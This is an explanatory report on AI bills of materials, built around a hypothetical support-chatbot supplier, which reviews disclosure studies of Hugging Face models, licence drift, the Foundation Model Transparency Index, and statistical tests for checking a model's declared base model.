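Brackwater trained its model on two datasets. Past Replies contains 40,000 answers that its own support staff wrote. OpenHelp QA is an invented public collection of questions and answers. To run the finished model, Brackwater uses PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users at once. In CycloneDX form, the main entries might look like this, with the hashes and the long identifier shortened:

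```json
"components": [
  {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "bom-ref": "ticketmate-model-2.1",
    "publisher": "Brackwater Software",
    "name": "ticketmate-model",
    "version": "2.1",
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5b0e..." } ],
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [
        {
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "publisher": "Rookery Labs",
          "name": "corvid-8b",
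          "version": "1.1",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/rookery/corvid-8b@4e1c...",
          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c7d3..." } ]
        }
      ]
    },
    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": {
        "task": "text-generation",
        "datasets": [
          { "ref": "past-replies-2026-03" },
          { "ref": "openhelp-qa-3" }
        ]
      }
    }
  },
  {
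    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "past-replies-2026-03",
    "name": "Past Replies",
    "version": "2026-03",
    "data": [ { "type": "dataset", "classification": "confidential" } ]
  },
  {
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "openhelp-qa-3",
    "name": "OpenHelp QA",
    "version": "3",
    "data": [ { "type": "dataset", "classification": "public" } ]
  },
  {
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "vllm-0.10.0",
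    "name": "vllm",
    "version": "0.10.0",
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/vllm@0.10.0"
  }
]
```

The ancestor's package URL points to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The full file would also list PyTorch and the other libraries, with their dependencies.

Brackwater can fill in some entries from its own records. For others it has to trust whoever supplied the model or dataset, and a few require facts that no one further down the supply chain can obtain.

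| Entry | What Brackwater can write | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Own model: name, version, hash | ticketmate-model 2.1, with a hash of the finished weights | Brackwater knows |
| Base model: name, version, hash | Corvid-8B 1.1, with a hash of the downloaded weights | Brackwater knows |
| Libraries | vLLM, PyTorch and their dependencies | Brackwater knows |
| Past Replies: origin and processing | Its own support desk; staff removed customers' names | Brackwater knows |
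| Corvid: licence | The licence that Rookery published | Rookery |
| Corvid: training method and ancestors | "Trained from scratch", according to its model card | Rookery |
| Corvid: training data in general | "Public web pages and licensed books" | Rookery |
| OpenHelp QA: creator, licence, collection method | The details on the dataset's web page | The dataset's creator |
| Corvid: the exact pages in its training data | Unknown, because Rookery has not released them | Nobody downstream can know |
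| OpenHelp QA: who wrote each answer, and whether a model generated it | Unknown, because the creator kept no record | Nobody downstream can know |

Most of the entries that Brackwater knows are ones that a tool can match. The hospital searching for Corvid can therefore find it if Brackwater gives the right identifier, even without knowing which web pages Rookery used. The AI BOM is less helpful to a customer worried about the training data. If a publisher discovers that someone posted poisoned text online to corrupt models, the customer cannot tell from the entry "public web pages" whether Corvid was trained on that text.

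The customer cannot always check what Brackwater knows. If it has the weights, it can hash them to confirm that it received version 2.1. It can also compare the listed hash for Corvid with the hash of Rookery's public files, which would confirm that the entry describes the real Corvid, but not that Brackwater started from it. For that, the customer would have to trust Brackwater, test the model or get other evidence, such as signed training records.

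One of the two unknown entries could still be filled, because Rookery knows what it trained Corvid on and could release the information. The origin of the OpenHelp answers is probably lost. CISA distinguishes unknown from withheld information, but both entries are unknown to Brackwater, so a customer reading the list would not learn that pressing Rookery might get the information released. A useful AI BOM would record both that information is missing and who has it.

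Brackwater would know less if it had fine-tuned a hosted model through a provider's service. It would still have its own datasets and the provider's name for the model, but it would have no weights to hash and would depend on the provider to announce changes. In the G7 list, a supplier can describe under "System data flow" which outside services its product contacts and what it sends them.

### The case for AI BOMs

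Friedman and Leiserson make the fullest case for these lists. Their most practical argument, which also applies to SBOMs, is that a list speeds up the search when someone reports a compromised model or dataset. They also expect the lists to affect the market, because suppliers have a reason to avoid poor sources and learn more about their own products if buyers can see where models and data come from. They want organisations that use AI in critical work to treat models and data as part of their supply chain and check them as they do other purchases.

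The first argument is the strongest because it depends only on the entries a company like Brackwater can fill in. The market argument depends on buyers reading the lists and choosing differently as a result, and there is little evidence that buyers do this with ordinary SBOMs. The memo gives reasons to expect benefits but does not measure them. Friedman and Leiserson do report that more than one major contractor claims to use AI BOMs internally already, partly in anticipation of government rules.

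Other specialists reacted similarly to the G7 list. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber gives the example of a hospital that is buying a medical device containing AI and needs to know where the AI came from and how its developers trained it. Bardenstein was concerned about how easily organisations could put the guidance into practice. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats thought it covered 80 to 90% of what is needed. Both have built AI BOM generators, so they know the practical problems and stand to gain if more companies need such tools.

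### What a list of parts does not capture

Raidman mainly criticised the guidance for not dealing adequately with what happens while a system is running. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this as a limit of AI BOMs in general. An AI system may look up documents, call other programs and act on what it reads, and an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) may start, use someone's access rights and disappear when it has finished. TicketMate might consult a customer's help pages before drafting each answer. The AI BOM could record this, but the pages may change daily, and anyone able to edit them could influence the replies.

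The G7 agencies considered adding an element for how much a system can decide or do by itself, which they thought could help buyers judge how much damage a compromised system might cause, especially with agents. They left it out as a separate element because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. Leaving it out makes that damage harder to judge. One customer might let TicketMate draft replies for staff to approve, while another lets it send them and issue refunds. The models, datasets and libraries would be identical, but a hidden trigger in Corvid would be far more dangerous to the second customer. "Intended application area" comes closest to covering this, but its examples are fields such as finance and medicine.

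The agencies also write that an AI BOM "by itself is not sufficient" and that organisations must connect it to scanners, security notices and other tools. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that the list, combined with the right tools, "effectively ensures the cybersecurity of an AI system". That claim is too strong, because a tool can look up only what the AI BOM's author recorded. It also needs a notice that identifies the affected model the same way the list does. If the warning about Corvid gives only the name and the AI BOM gives only a hash, a search will find no match.

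### Whether fifty elements can be a minimum

Friedman told CyberScoop that the G7 document was good but mislabelled: "These aren't the minimum elements." NTIA's 2021 list was a minimum because a file without those fields was not a proper SBOM. The G7 agencies call their elements a minimum but say that nobody has to include them. Raidman disagreed with Friedman and thought the guidance had finally provided a clear baseline.

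Friedman is right about what the word should mean, and the difference matters to buyers. Under the G7 text, a supplier could omit the hash and the dataset provenance and still say it had followed voluntary guidance. Friedman and Leiserson also object that some elements, especially "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. The same could be said of the operational performance figures. A system's uptime changes constantly, and knowing it would not help anyone trace a compromised component.

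They propose a shorter starting list instead, in addition to a full SBOM. The draft legislation in their memo lists 21 fields for officials to consider, all about models and datasets. They treat a model's lineage as a basic field, although they expect difficulty with merged or heavily retrained models. They consider a dataset's original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history harder to include, because downstream users often cannot obtain this information or describe it consistently. Under the draft, officials would have 540 days to settle the minimum elements, working with industry, researchers and others. Officials would then have to require AI BOMs in new contracts within another 180 days.

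Buyers would not have to wait for this. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts could first require suppliers to keep records of their components and answer questions about them. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of certain software without prescribing a format. A European customer could ask Brackwater whether anyone had collected its training data outside the reach of privacy law, and accept a signed assurance or an outside assessment in place of the details. But the customer would again depend on attestations, and Friedman and Leiserson warn that vague requirements would give suppliers too little reason to keep good records.

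Neither approach solves the problem of trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson write that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as confidential. The entries for data origin will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson still want these fields in the minimum, with each gap marked "unknown", hoping that repeated admissions will shift expectations. Customers might instead get used to the word, particularly if every major supplier writes it.

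## What published models disclose

A company that builds on someone else's model has to fill in much of its AI BOM from what the developer has published. For openly shared models, this usually means the model's page on Hugging Face, where the developer can tag the licence, datasets and base model and write a model card. Researchers have analysed millions of these pages. Developers of hosted models have no standard page, so researchers have scored their disclosures company by company. Both kinds of study measure only what a customer can find out unaided. A legal duty to disclose might bring out more of what developers know but don't publish.

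### A completeness score for 97,940 models

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face. They kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and ran each through a free generator from the OWASP Foundation. The generator gathers what it can from a model's page and files, writes it into a CycloneDX file and gives the file a completeness score out of 100. The mean score was 54.31.

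The generator sorts fields into five categories, each worth a fixed number of points, and calculates each category's score as follows:

points earned = points available × (fields filled ÷ fields in the category)

Metadata, for instance, has five fields and is worth 20 points. Nearly every file had a purpose and a supplier but no domain, type of autonomy or compliance standard, and so earned 20 × (2 ÷ 5) = 8 points. The generator adds up the five results, then applies penalties. Two or three missing "critical" fields lower the total by 10%, and four or more lower it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields lower it by another 5%.

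The published category averages are enough to rebuild the mean:

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

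A 5% penalty on every file would lower the 57.00 to about 54.2, slightly below the published mean. The difference would make sense if roughly one file in twenty did not receive the penalty.

The list is less complete than a score of 54 suggests, because every file gets 20 points before the developer has disclosed anything. Those points are for four required fields that the generator can fill in itself: the file's format, the version of that format, a serial number and the edition of the file. Without them, the average file earned 37 of the remaining 80 points. The generator can also take several basic facts, such as the model's name and package URL, from the model's address on the site. As a result, even the emptiest file scored 46.6, while the fullest scored 68.7.

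Fields that depend more on the developer were often empty:

| Information in the file | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 24,884 | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9,555 | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 211 | 0.2% |

The fields in the study include neither the base model nor a hash of the weights, so a file could score high and still be useless to a hospital that needs to know which of its products contain a model made from Corvid-8B.

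### Why a filled field may not be a true one

Almost every file had something in its description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A score that counts filled fields gives a placeholder the same credit as a careful paragraph.

Dataset names have a similar problem. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked up 12,514 dataset names that developers had entered on Hugging Face and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. The other names may have been misspelt, or the datasets may have been private, deleted or stored elsewhere. A completeness score would count all 12,514 as disclosed.

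A name that matches a real dataset can still be wrong, and the developer may have trained on other datasets without mentioning them. The generator copies what the page contains and cannot check it against the model. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 of the files by hand, but only to confirm that their software had recorded the scores correctly.

Empty fields can mislead too. The field for training information was empty in all 97,940 files, although the generator had recorded training settings for 24,884 models and datasets for 38,542. The field for intended use was also always empty, even though describing intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card. The generator probably failed to recognise this information or didn't look for it, and the researchers acknowledge that its methods may affect which fields appear. The average of 19.51% for model cards therefore probably understates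 what developers wrote. Another generator might give quite different results, as SBOM tools did when researchers compared them.

### Popular models and the rest

Only about one model in thirty had more than 100 downloads. This threshold makes sense for a study of reuse, because buyers are much more likely to come across popular models. But popular models may also be better documented. Jewitt and colleagues found a training dataset named for only 7.1% of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025, compared with 39.4% in the later study of downloaded models. They also cite an earlier study that put the share at about 14%.

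The three studies used different dates and methods, so the gap does not measure the effect of popularity alone. Still, if a law required AI BOMs for every public model, most developers would have to fill in a dataset field they now leave blank.

The download threshold also affects the makeup of the sample. About 84% of the models were text generators. Of the 269 models that shared the top score, many belonged to well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and a large share were compressed copies. Anyone can republish a model in compressed form and copy its documentation, so one well-documented original may count many times in the average.

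Models with a linked research paper were better documented. About 65% of them named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. Among models with both a paper and a dataset, 49% described technical limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. Erfan and colleagues present these only as associations. Developers who write papers probably document their work more carefully anyway, so requiring a link to a paper might do little to improve documentation.

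### Model family trees

Developers who upload a fine-tuned model can tag the model it came from, and software can follow these tags to build a family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) did this for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 language model contained 147 models over five generations. Some other trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

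About 67% of all models had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. Where both a model and one derived from it had cards, the derived model's card was on average about half as long. Around 30% of derived models had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that the developer's software had written at least part of the text.

A buyer who uses a model several generations removed from the original may therefore find little on its page and have to check the cards of the models it was built from. The base-model entry is especially valuable because it lets the buyer trace those models one generation at a time. But in the count by Jewitt and colleagues, only 29.6% of models declared a base model. The rest include models that developers trained from scratch, so the share of fine-tunes with an undeclared parent is unknown.

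Derived models matter because they are widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face to fine-tunes, 16% to models given further general training, and 4% to compressed versions. The site's data and the model cards lacked some of the information the researchers wanted, so four trained annotators examined models by hand to determine, among other things, whether each model derived from another.

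A model's documentation is a poor substitute for a tag naming its parent. Laufer and colleagues found that related models had more similar metadata than random pairs did. However, two fine-tunes of the same model usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, because developers tended to change the same things. Someone using metadata to identify a missing parent could perhaps find the right family, but could easily mistake a sibling for the parent.

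The trees also depend on what developers chose to record. If a developer did not tag a model's parent, the two models appear unrelated. The researchers note that companies often release several sizes of a model as separate base models, which end up in separate trees. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, for example, count as two families. If the developer trained both on the same poisoned data, a search of one tree would not find the other model.

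### Licences that change down the chain

Developers fill in the licence more often than any other entry that depends on them, but it often changes between a model and its fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. The change was usually from a licence that restricts how people may use a model, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to a permissive one, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that allows almost any use.

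Some of these changes may be legitimate, and a switch between two permissive licences may harm nobody. But the Gemma licence prohibits certain uses, and it requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the Gemma licence. When Gemma's descendants changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

Suppose Rookery Labs had released Corvid-8B under a licence that forbids military use, and a hobbyist had published a fine-tune of it labelled "MIT". A company that builds on the fine-tune could copy that label accurately into its AI BOM and still sell the product to a defence contractor without knowing about Rookery's restriction. A correct base-model entry would at least let the contractor compare the two licences.

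Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences further, from datasets to models and on to applications. They started with 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. To reach applications, they searched GitHub for Python code that loaded any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and found 136,375 projects. They then used a set of rules to decide whether each pair of licences was compatible, and compared the results with those from two other sets of rules.

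| Step | Links checked | Conflicts under their own rules | Under rules based on an EU tool | Under rules from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The share of links between models and applications that have a licence conflict ranges from about one in three to one in ninety, depending on the rules used. Most of the difference comes from licences written for AI models, which account for 84.9% of the conflicts found between models and applications. In all of those cases, the application had a permissive licence. The EU rules were designed for conventional software and do not deal with the use restrictions in AI licences, so 3.2% is probably too low.

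The 35.5% may be too high as an estimate of how often somebody has broken a licence. It is better evidence of how often the labels differ. Code that loads a model by name often downloads it when the program runs, so the project on GitHub need not contain a copy. A programmer who publishes only their own code under the MIT licence has not necessarily relicensed the model. Jewitt and colleagues note that AI licences commonly let an application's own code have a different licence, as long as the model's original terms come with it.

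The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for the application in 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications. It could not help when the problem began earlier in the supply chain, for example when someone had trained a model on data licensed only for non-commercial use. The application's developer would then need a different model, but would realise this only if they knew about the dataset.

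### Licence labels without the licence

A licence entry can also be hard to rely on even when nobody has changed it. Permissive licences mainly require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and copyright notice. In a 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues looked for both in 28,724 chains whose dataset, model and application all had permissive labels.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
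|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large companies did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organisations, only seven included both the text and the notice. The researchers suggest that much of the difference between GitHub and Hugging Face comes from how the two sites handle licences. GitHub projects usually include a licence file, whereas Hugging Face users normally select a licence as a tag on the model's page.

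The legal effect of a missing file is less clear than these percentages suggest. The conditions apply to people who reuse the work, so an owner who labels their own model "MIT" without attaching the text has not broken the licence. But the next developer has no notice to pass on and may not know whose name belongs in it. Jewitt and colleagues are not lawyers and do not claim to settle whether the licence still applies.

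They also checked the few cases where the original was complete. The copyright notice survived in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model, and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application. Some of those applications may have had no duty to include it because they load the model without redistributing it. The sample was unusual, because the researchers could trace only models whose developers had named their datasets and whose users had published code. They decline to extrapolate from it, since developers who disclose their datasets may be more careful about licences.

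Licence changes may matter more in future. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the share of downloads going to models with fully open licences is falling, mainly because models with acceptable-use policies are replacing them. If developers of fine-tunes keep dropping these restrictions, more of the licence entries in AI BOMs will be wrong.

### What the leading companies disclose

For hosted models, the most systematic evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. It assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and companies could then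 contest the results. The mean score was 40.69 out of 100.

Companies did worst on the 34 "upstream" indicators, which cover the training data, computing power and methods that went into a model. Two of these indicators are whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data and its five largest sources of synthetic data. Companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 points, with a median of 6. Midjourney and Mistral earned none, while OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most three each. One company earned all 34, so full disclosure was possible for at least one commercial developer. The only upstream fact that a large majority of companies disclosed was who had supplied the computing power, which would not help anyone trace a poisoned dataset.

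Some points were not especially hard to earn. If another party held the information, a company could generally get the point by stating that it lacked the information and naming who had it. An AI BOM could mark its gaps in the same way.

Another indicator covers whether a company discloses the models that its own model derives from, including through distillation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies a zero on the group of four indicators that includes this one: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. These scores do not show that the companies were concealing a base model, since a company that trained its model from scratch without saying so would presumably not have earned the point either.

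Companies that release their weights scored higher on average, but three of the most influential, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30 out of 100. More recent evidence also suggests that open weights rarely come with open data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases gave the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so the obstacle to releasing data is not purely technical.

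### Three years of transparency scores

The index has existed since 2023, and its scores rose sharply before falling again.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Scores on upstream matters | 20% on data, 17% on computing | 46% overall | 27% overall |

The figures for data and computing come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and the 46% comes from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

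The lower 2025 scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made several of the rest stricter. Fewer companies also took part. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports for the first time, and the new facts they published in them accounted for much of that year's rise. In 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for six of the 13 companies from public sources. Mistral, which lost 37 points, wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

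A few companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before, which is some evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency in 2025, but it probably relies on the same index, so it adds little independent support. The finding on training data is better supported than the overall trend, because companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions of the index.

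The index measures whether a company discloses something, and the scorers could not check it against internal records. The scores also partly reflect effort, since they rose by an average of nearly ten points after companies saw their first results in 2025 and responded.

Commercial pressure may affect disclosure too. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) averaged about five times as many upstream points as the other nine. Business customers may ask more questions about where a model came from, which would support the argument that buyers can push suppliers towards better records. But four companies are a very small group, and IBM's total of 95 raises the group's average a good deal. One company that declined to take part also told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that focus on business customers.

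## Experiments on checking a declared base model or training dataset

The scorers of the transparency index could not compare companies' disclosures with internal records, and neither can a customer who reads an AI BOM. Brackwater could name the wrong base model by mistake, or leave one out because its licence forbids commercial use. Researchers have tried to catch such errors and omissions by testing the finished model for signs of its origin, or by having a trusted system record the training as it happens. The tests work well for base models when the tester has the weights, less well when the tester can only send the model questions, and poorly for datasets.

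### Searching a program for unlisted libraries

A buyer who doubts an ordinary SBOM can examine the program itself. Binary analysis tools search compiled code for traces of known libraries, such as error messages, function names or characteristic sequences of instructions. The buyer can then compare the results with the SBOM. CISA suggests such tools but gives no error rates for them. They miss some libraries, as common scanners did with Log4j, and a compiler can make the search harder by rearranging code and removing names. But when a tool finds a library, an analyst can usually point to the library's code in the product.

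A model file contains billions of numbers and no function names, and a hash cannot link a fine-tuned model to its base. But fine-tuning usually changes each number only slightly and leaves the numbers in the same order, so researchers can compare two models' numbers to test whether one was fine-tuned from the other.

### Comparing the weights of two models

Before training a model from scratch, developers fill it with random numbers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models grew from separate random starts. They use the fact that each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that each have their own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary. Someone could shuffle them, rearrange the connections to match, and get a model that gives exactly the same answers. The first unit in one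 model therefore has no reason to resemble the first unit in an unrelated model. The main test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and list the row of weights for each unit.
2. Pair every unit in the first model with one in the second, so that the paired rows are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check whether the pairing preserves the order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on. For unrelated models, the pairing should look like a random shuffle.
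4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated, and combine the p-values from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. Pairs of Llama 2 with unrelated models showed no sign of a relationship, with p-values such as 0.60 and 0.36. The test detected even Llemma, a fine-tune trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the p-values were spread widely, as expected for unrelated models.

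The test detects shared weights, so it counts a model made by distillation as independent of the model whose outputs it learned from. A developer could therefore leave that original model out of an AI BOM without failing the test. The test also counts two fine-tunes of the same base as related. If Brackwater had started from a stranger's fine-tune of Corvid-8B and declared only Corvid-8B, the test would support the entry, and the customer would not learn that the stranger's model had been used.

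A developer can hide a base model from the simple test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which uses two sets of calculations in each layer that a developer apparently has to shuffle together to keep the model working. The test matches the units of two models separately by each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. The results were spread about evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and were almost zero for the related pairs. The test still worked when the researchers replaced one layer's units with new ones trained from scratch, which they tried for each of 32 layers. It can also find parts reused from another model, such as the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta used in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. But it has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody can list every possible way to disguise a model.

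Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start with a different part of the model, the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. Their method looks for the reordering of columns that best lines up the two models' tables and calculates a score, *c*. If each token has *n* numbers, the p-value is roughly at most:

log p = log(n!) − c²/2

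The first term is a penalty for trying every possible order, since with enough attempts something will match by chance. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, represents each token with 896 numbers, so the penalty is about 5,199 and the score must exceed about 102 to count as evidence.

The researchers tested this by replacing that model's embedding table with a new one trained for a different set of tokens. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, the score was 94.5, too low to show any relation to the original. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. A developer could pass a check of the embeddings alone by replacing them and training only briefly, although the rest of the weights could still be tested.

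Adding random noise is a less effective way to hide a model's origin. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings themselves to a similar model, its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing. The alignment score stayed above 99% of its maximum, so the model's origin was still detectable.

The method classified every pair of models correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such tests. The researchers acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might escape it, and that it cannot tell which of several related models is the closest relative. An extremely small p-value rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show who copied whom or whether they had permission.

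### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, a group called the Honest AGI Community argued in an online analysis that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and had not trained it from scratch, as the company claimed.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the weights in attention, the part of each layer that relates the words in a text to one another. Each layer's attention has four tables of weights, and the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table, a measure of how widely its weights vary. Plotted layer by layer, these values give four curves per model, and the researchers measured how closely the curves of two models match in shape. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would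 be a perfect match. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

Qwen2.5-14B uses all its weights for every token, whereas Pangu contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them at a time. Developers can turn the first kind of model into the second by copying parts of the network and continuing to train, which they call upcycling. Yoon and colleagues showed that an earlier Qwen model, which Alibaba had openly upcycled, kept curves much like those of the model it was made from. This makes their explanation for Pangu plausible but does not rule out others.

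Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Using someone's code is different from using their weights, so this neither confirms nor rebuts the charge. The Decoder reported that the analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. An anonymous person described as a Huawei employee also alleged that the company had used other firms' models, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*, but nobody appears to have verified this.

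The correlation is much weaker evidence than the p-values from the other weight tests. It reduces each table of millions of weights to a single number, and Yoon and colleagues did not estimate how often unrelated models would score above 0.9. Later assessments of the method disagree. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, it was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench. But *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), which used more than 110 pairs of models, found that the method's scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for models of different sizes in the same series.

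Chen and colleagues also found that models in the same series tend to have similar statistical patterns even at different sizes. Those models share a training recipe, so a recipe can apparently shape the curves without copying of weights. Huawei might have made training choices similar to Alibaba's, though it is unclear whether that could produce a correlation as high as 0.927. Yoon and colleagues also accuse Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report, but the correlation cannot support that accusation, which depends on what Huawei's staff did and knew.

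Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin". Since the weights are public, anyone can run the stronger tests on them. Huawei could also support its denial with copies of the model saved early in training, which would look nearly random if training started from scratch. An AI BOM entry reading "trained from scratch" would have added nothing to the dispute, because Huawei was already saying that.

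### Comparing the answers of two models

When a supplier keeps its weights private, a tester can only compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same short, random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", because nearly any model would continue with "be".

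A raw match rate is weak evidence of ancestry, since unrelated models often agree. The researchers therefore measure how often the suspect model agrees with control models, which are similar to the candidate parent but certainly not ancestors of the suspect. They conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control. A statistical correction keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5% however many controls they use.

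The test was tried on two sets of models from Hugging Face. Set A had 10 general-purpose base models and 100 derived ones, each with one to four billion parameters. Set B had 57 base models and 383 derived ones, all smaller than those in Set A and more varied. In the table below, precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

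| Prompts per model | Set A: precision | Set A: recall | Set B: precision | Set B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test found more parents but also produced more false positives, because it began to pick up faint similarities unrelated to descent. With 500 specially selected prompts per model, it was about as accurate as with 3,000 random ones.

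Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% on set A and below 10% on set B. Medical models tend to agree with each other, so a tester who uses only general models as controls may mistake a shared subject for a shared origin. Precision also depends on how many of the tested models are really derived from another model, so if a buyer screened a hundred honest suppliers, any accusation would be false.

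The test is better at confirming a declared parent than at finding a hidden one. When Nikolić and colleagues tested a single suspected parent, precision was close to 100%, so a customer could rely on a result showing that TicketMate's model came from Corvid. A failure to confirm would prove little, because the test misses 10–20% of derived models even with 3,000 prompts. If Brackwater claimed to have trained its model from scratch, the customer would have to test every plausible parent and could never be sure the right one was included.

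Heavy fine-tuning can also make a base model hard to identify from outputs. Zhu and colleagues compared models' output probabilities and found that CodeLlama, a programming model based on Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Their test of the models' weights easily identified the relationship. Nikolić and colleagues did not test cases where developers deliberately alter outputs to avoid detection, and their largest models were far smaller than those behind leading commercial services.

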